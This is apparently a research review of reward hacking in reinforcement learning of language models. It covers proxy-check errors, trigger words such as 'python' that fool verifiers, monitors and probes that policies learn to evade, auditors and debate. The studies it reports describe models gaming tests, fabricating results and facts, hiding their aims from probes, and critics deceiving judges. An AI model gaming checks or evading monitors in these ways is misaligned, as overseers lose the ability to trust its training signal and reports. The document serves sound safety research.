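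*Scalable oversight* is the study of how to supervise AI systems on tasks where human judgment is expensive or unreliable. Mallen and Belrose, following a 2016 definition by Amodei and colleagues, treat it as the problem of making good supervision cheaper. For example, experts can often find out whether a large program has a hidden security flaw if they spend long enough on it. On this view, developers can use accuracy per dollar to compare methods that make each label more accurate, such as giving human judges AI assistants, with methods that get more out of inaccurate labels, such as weak-to-strong training.

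The cost view fits less well for questions where no amount of money buys a reliable answer, such as whether a research program will produce useful results in twenty years. Developers then have no trusted labels to weigh against the weak ones. Mallen and Belrose acknowledge that it is unclear how closely their tasks resemble those that challenge human experts.

### When training changes what gets labeled

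Most of these experiments use fixed classification tasks. The weak labeler rates a set of examples once, and the student's learning doesn't change which examples are in it. If quick tests wrongly accept one program in 1,000 in a fixed collection, one in 1,000 of the student's training labels is wrong, however long it trains.

In reinforcement learning, by contrast, training makes the wrongly accepted programs more common. Classification tasks don't put this pressure on the proxy. They also leave out the problem of finding good outputs, which Mallen and Belrose mention as a further difficulty. Their 90% figure therefore doesn't show what share of rewards can safely come from a proxy. Ye and Benton's label savings and the experiments that mixed true and proxy rewards are more relevant evidence, because both come from training policies against a proxy.

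Zhu and colleagues' theory has the same gap, although its subject is reward hacking. It assumes people compare responses from the starting policy, and developers have enough of these comparisons to learn the proxy's preferences exactly. Its conditions don't limit how wrong a real reward model's scores can be for outputs the policy writes later.

In the estimation example, developers with \$100 bought 216 weak and 78 trusted labels, together worth as much as 147 trusted labels when $b^2$ was 0.01. Suppose training against the weak labels raises $b^2$ to 0.25. If the developers still combine the labels with the old weights, their estimate is only as precise as one from 17 trusted labels. They would do better to use the 78 trusted labels alone.

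## When the trusted check is itself weak or wrong

The calculations so far assume the trusted check is correct, but test suites have gaps and experts make mistakes. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of errors in the automatic checks used for training. In one study, four setups of common math checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of answers that were mathematically equivalent to the answer key. About 20% of the labels in PRM800K, the dataset behind PURE's step scores, are wrong. Whether more checks can fix such errors depends on what causes them.

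### Random, systematic and exploitable errors

An error is *random* if it doesn't depend on what the output contains. For example, a tired expert might misjudge one program in five, whatever the program looks like. Taking the majority verdict of several independent experts makes such errors less common. If each expert is wrong 20% of the time, a majority of three is wrong 10.4% of the time and a majority of nine 2.0%.

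A *systematic* error depends on the output or the task, so repeating the check doesn't remove it. For example, a program that compares text may reject the answer 0.5 because the answer key has 1/2. A systematic error is *exploitable* if the check wrongly accepts outputs with some feature and the policy can produce that feature often enough for training to reinforce it. A mistake in the answer key for one problem is systematic but hard to exploit, because the policy doesn't choose its problems.

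Suppose that neither the quick tests nor the full suite for the second-largest-number task contains a negative number. A program that starts its search from 0 then passes both, although it returns 0 for −3, −5, −8 instead of −5. Let $a$ be the reward for passing, $c$ the reward for a caught hack, $p$ the audit rate and $m$ the chance that the trusted check misses this hack. The hack's average reward is

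$$a - p\,(1-m)(a-c)$$

With $a$ = 3.5, $c$ = −2.5 and half of the passes audited, the hack earns an average of 0.5 if the check never misses it and 1.1 if the check misses a random 20%. Raising the audit rate to 62.5% brings the average back to 0.5. But if the check always misses the hack, $m$ = 1 and the hack earns 3.5 at any audit rate. Dividing the correction by the audit probability doesn't help, because the correction is always zero.

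The audit results would also be misleading. If audits eliminate the program that fails on repeated maximums and the program that fails on negative numbers replaces it, the measured hack rate falls to zero while the true rate stays the same. To find the second program, developers need a different kind of check, such as having a programmer read accepted programs.

Adding judges of the same kind helps less than adding the same number of independent judges. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that nine leading language models used as judges provide about as much information as two independent votes. If every pair of judges has a correlation of ρ, nine judges are equivalent to 9/(1 + 8ρ) independent ones, so the correlation would be about 0.44 for nine judges to equal two.

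### What random errors do to training

Suppose a check accepts a random 90% of correct outputs and a random 30% of incorrect ones. Correct outputs then receive an average reward of 0.9, and incorrect ones 0.3. Subtracting the group's mean reward from both leaves the difference between them at 0.6, compared with 1 for an exact check. This difference, the acceptance rate for correct outputs minus the rate for incorrect ones, is called $J$.

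*Rate or Fate?* (2026) finds that the sign of $J$ determines whether the policy improves or gets worse. When $J$ is positive, the policy improves, and random errors mostly slow training. When $J$ is zero, the policy learns nothing, and when $J$ is negative, it gets worse. At the same $J$, false acceptances tend to do more damage than false rejections. In an experiment with $J$ = 0.3, a coding model scored 14.6 when most errors were false acceptances and 16.0 when most were false rejections, compared with 20.8 with correct rewards.

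Some models tolerate a lot of random error in their rewards. In one study that Gupta and Joshi reviewed, Qwen2.5-7B scored 72.0% on a math benchmark when the rewards for 40% of questions were reversed, compared with 75.9% with correct rewards. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when only 30% were reversed, even though $J$ was still 0.4, so a positive $J$ does not guarantee that training will succeed.

Zhang uses the same theory to explain why weak tests did little harm in the MBPP experiments. Those tests were too lenient, but they still accepted correct programs far more often than incorrect ones. However, the undeserved rewards were concentrated on certain tasks, and an average over all tasks does not show this.

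### Errors that the policy can learn to cause

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, built different errors into an exact check and compared the results. They trained two models for 500 steps on arithmetic problems such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, using a variant of GRPO, then measured how often each model solved new problems.

| Error in the check | Qwen3-1.7B-Base | OLMo3-7B |
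|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| No error | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts a random 50% of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects a random 50% of right answers | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects right answers in a common math format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts wrong answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

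The models got around systematic rejections by changing how they wrote. When the check rejected every answer in English, Qwen switched to Chinese and then improved at arithmetic.

Systematic acceptances did far more harm. The rule that accepted near misses was accepting almost every output by about step 50. All the advantages were then close to zero, so learning stalled at a mediocre level. The two trigger words had different effects because a model that opened with "Certainly" still worked through the sum, while a model that learned to write "python" produced code it couldn't run and made up the result.

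Egashira and colleagues measure this with the *conditional advantage*, the average true advantage of the outputs that contain a trigger. Suppose one output in a group of four is correct, so its true advantage is +1.73 and each of the others has −0.58. A trigger that appears in the correct output and one wrong output has a conditional advantage of +0.58, while one that appears only in two wrong outputs has −0.58.

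They trained about 60 models, each with a different three-word phrase as the trigger. Common phrases with a negative conditional advantage led to collapse, and common phrases with a positive one led to a plateau. Rare phrases with a negative conditional advantage mostly disappeared. For example, "reason step by" and "let me verify" had almost the same conditional advantage, −0.13 and −0.14. The first appeared in 12.8% of outputs before training, and the model trained with it ended up repeating its instructions, with a true reward of 0.02. The second appeared in 5.9% of outputs before training, and its model reached a true reward of 0.89.

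The check's error rate before training was a poor predictor of how much it would harm the models. When the check accepted near misses on only one side of the right answer, it made fewer errors at first but left the models worse off, probably because training then pushed their answers consistently too high or too low.

### An exact check on some of the steps

Egashira and colleagues also tried using the exact check on some training steps and the faulty one on the rest. Using the exact check on one step in ten repaired most of the damage in the runs that had plateaued. With the "python" trigger, this only slowed the collapse, but using the exact check on every second step prevented it. At 256 outputs per step, one step in ten requires about 12,800 exact checks over a full run, and every second step requires about 64,000.

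In most cases the models kept the trigger and learned to combine it with correct reasoning. The faulty check then accepted everything, so all further learning came from the exact steps. Such a model does well on the task, but the faulty check can no longer detect its mistakes.

The trigger also did less harm when it worked only some of the time. When "python" earned an undeserved reward in 80% of cases, training was much slower but no longer collapsed completely. At 50%, the models didn't exploit the trigger at all. A check can be useful without catching every hack, as long as it catches each kind often enough. Honest attempts eventually succeeded about 90% of the time here, so a hack that worked half the time earned less reward than an honest attempt. On harder tasks, where honest attempts succeed less often, the check would probably need to catch hacks more often.

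### Monitors in place of the trusted check

Developers who have no exact check often use a *monitor*, a model that flags suspicious outputs. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda tested monitors on the LeetCode problems described earlier, where Qwen3-4B can replace the tests that grade it. One monitor was a *probe*, a small classifier that reads the policy's internal activations. They trained it on examples of deception from other tasks. The others were language models that judged the written answer. The table shows how well the monitors did on labeled answers before the policy was trained against them.

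| Monitor | Accuracy | Hacks flagged | Other answers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | 76% | 51% | 9.6% |
| Qwen3 235B | 85.7% | 67.3% | 3.5% |
| GLM 5.1 | 85.2% | 67.0% | 4.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 87.1% | 84.2% | 11.1% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 92.3% | 87.1% | 4.7% |

A passing answer again earned 3.5 points and a failing one 0.5, while a flagged answer lost 3. With the probe or Qwen3 235B as the monitor, most of the ten runs still ended in hacking. Policies trained against Qwen3 235B solved 12.7% of new problems, hardly more than before training. Those trained against GLM 5.1 solved 19.4%, although the two monitors were almost equally accurate at the start.

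The judge's accuracy before training predicted little because the policy learned to evade it. In the first three runs against Qwen3 235B, the judge's accuracy fell by 43%. The other three judges, which were not used in training, lost between 30% and 34% on the same answers, so a second judge would have been a weak safeguard. Hacks learned under the judge more often came with explanations or printed test results that made them look legitimate. Each of these features was only weakly associated with the judge's errors, so they don't fully explain the decline.

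Wong and colleagues also simulated monitors by flipping a random share of the true labels. Simulated monitors with 70% and 90% accuracy did at least as well as real ones of equal or higher accuracy, because their errors had no pattern for the policy to exploit. With 90% accuracy, a successful hack earned an average of 3.5 − 0.9 × 3 = 0.8. An honest attempt, which succeeded about 35% of the time, earned more on average, at 0.5 + 0.35 × 3 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.25.

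More generally, if honest attempts succeed with probability $s$ and a monitor with random errors has accuracy $q$, hacking pays less than honest work when

$$q > 1 - \frac{s}{2}$$

The threshold drops from 82.5% to 70% as the success rate rises from 35% to 60%, so easier problems should reduce hacking. Without a monitor, the number of runs that hacked fell from all ten on the hard problems to six of ten on the easy ones.

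Giving partial credit for each test passed helped much less. Hacking began slightly later, though the delay could have been due to chance, and ended up about as common. Partial credit raised the average reward in each group, which lowered the advantage of the first hacks but left it positive.

A monitor can also get worse during a run that looks clean. In one run with a very sensitive probe, no hacking appeared, but the policy's activations shifted during training, and the share of known hacks the probe could detect fell from 89% to 48%. Training against a monitor can teach a model to hide its aims instead of changing them.

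### Penalizing flagged outputs or removing them

Developers can remove flagged outputs from the update instead of penalizing them, which is called *screening*. Wong and colleagues screened with perfect labels in ten runs, and hacking still emerged in four. The labels matched their definition of hacking, but that definition was too narrow. As in *Steering RL Training*, it excluded answers that replaced the tests but also solved the problem, so those answers kept their reward.

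Screening stopped the policy from shifting its activations to evade the probe, because flagged answers no longer affected training. Hacks that the probe had missed from the start could still spread. Screening had no benefit with the language-model judges.

Heavier penalties suppressed hacking more but put more pressure on the policy to avoid the monitor's flags. When the penalty was proportional to the probe's score and twice the usual size, the policy degenerated in 40% of runs, submitting worthless answers such as an empty response or a program that printed a greeting, because the monitor didn't flag them.

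The best setups flagged far more outputs. In a second environment, patients' questions suggested a diagnosis, and the reward gave half marks for agreeing with a wrong suggestion. Lowering the probe's threshold raised the share of hacks it flagged from 18% to 75%, but it also flagged 48% of the other answers. Combined with easier questions and screening, the lower threshold reduced hacking by 22.4 percentage points, to the level of a model trained without the loophole, and lowered performance by 1.2 points. The probe's overall accuracy was 61%, slightly lower than before.

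In a third environment, the reward gave too much weight to detail in short biographies, so the policy made up facts. A stronger judge with a lower threshold cut hacking by 86.2 points, while the best probe cut it by only 9. With that judge, sources supported 32% of the policy's claims, compared with 11% without a monitor and 49% when the reward did not have this flaw.

Good monitors also need trusted labels. Wong and colleagues trained another probe on the coding task, using roughly 7,900 labeled answers from three runs in which the policy had already hacked. The probe prevented hacking when they repeated those runs. In new runs it still suppressed hacking, but the policy's activations shifted about as much as they had with the first probe.

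### Training an auditor against a hacker

A monitor trained on old hacks may miss new ones. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, therefore train the monitor against a model that looks for hacks. This hacker earns reward for a high score from a fixed reward model and for getting past the auditor. The auditor reads the reward model's internal activations and estimates the probability $A$ that a response is genuine. Developers then freeze the auditor and train the real policy on

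$$R_{\text{gated}} = R \cdot A^{\gamma}$$

where $R$ is the reward model's score and γ sets the strictness. With γ = 3, a response that the auditor considers 90% likely to be genuine keeps 73% of its score, and one at 20% keeps less than 1%. The rule only makes sense for positive scores, because shrinking a negative score toward zero would raise it.

Beigi and colleagues tested the auditor on 500 genuine responses and 500 hacks with similarly high proxy scores. Its average estimate was 0.89 for the genuine responses and 0.21 for the hacks, while the reward model's scores averaged 0.91 and 0.89, respectively. The next table shows results from training Llama-3.1-8B on programming tasks where it could game the tests.

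| Training | Answers that game the tests | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 3.8% | 31.6% |
| Reward model alone | 56.9% | 37.1% |
| Reward model retrained on the hacker's outputs | 32.3% | 36.8% |
| Reward model with auditor | 18.4% | 38.4% |

The auditor cut gaming by about two-thirds without lowering performance, but gaming was still nearly five times as common as before training. GPT-4 classified which answers counted as gaming, so these figures depend on another fallible check.

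The protection also depended on which kind of hack the auditor was trained on. An auditor trained on sycophancy lowered code gaming only from 61.3% to 48.2%, while one trained on code lowered it to 19.6%. The method needs access to the reward model's activations, and Beigi and colleagues note that it may not catch problems that come from the preference data. If people consistently preferred a certain kind of wrong answer, the auditor would learn to treat it as genuine.

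### Helping a weak judge with debate

Developers can also make a weak judge's task easier by having a critic point out possible errors. A reviewer may not notice that a program fails when the largest value in a list appears more than once. If a critic points to the list 7, 7, 4, the reviewer only has to work through that case. In *debate*, which Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, one model gives an answer, another argues against it, and a judge decides which model is right.

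Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested this on competition-style math problems in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (reinforcement learning from AI feedback). They trained a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash both to write solutions as a solver and to attack them as a critic. The judge was a fixed, weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which voted eight times on whether the final answer was right. The solver's reward was the share of votes in its favor, and the critic's was the remaining share. They used the true answers only to measure the results.

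Kenton and colleagues define reward hacking as a fall in the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth. Without a critic, this correlation fell steadily. The solver learned to insert text that imitated the judge or a critic. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained such text. With a critic, the correlation stayed stable for much longer and the imitation didn't develop.

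Accuracy on new problems peaked at 72.6% without the critic, 74.7% with it and 77.3% when training used the true answers, so debate recovered 45% of the performance gap. As training continued, accuracy fell without the critic but stayed near its peak with it. This stability matters more than the 2-point gain in peak accuracy because developers who have no true answers can't tell when to stop training.

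The critic can exploit the judge too. In early runs with no word limit, it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every debate because the judge favored length. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this but left less room to explain subtle errors. Kenton and colleagues think that, without such restrictions, critics will learn to hack the judge by default. They cite a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues in which solutions became more accurate but the critic deceived the judge with false objections.

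They also weakened the judge by preventing it from reasoning and limiting its verdicts to 50 words. Hacking then began sooner, and the critic learned to invent quotations. Letting the solver reply to the critic made up for much of this, bringing accuracy close to that of debate with the normal judge. Replies showed no benefit in early tests with the normal judge.

Debate also takes longer to train, since only half of each batch trains the model to solve problems. Debate may work unusually well for math, because a judge can often check a specific objection. A persuasive but false objection may be harder to reject on questions of taste or values.

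In a final experiment, Kenton and colleagues trained the critic with true answers. It learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones, but when its reward depended on convincing the judge of the truth, it improved only slowly. Developers with some trusted labels may therefore do better to use them to train a new judge than to train a critic to persuade the old one.
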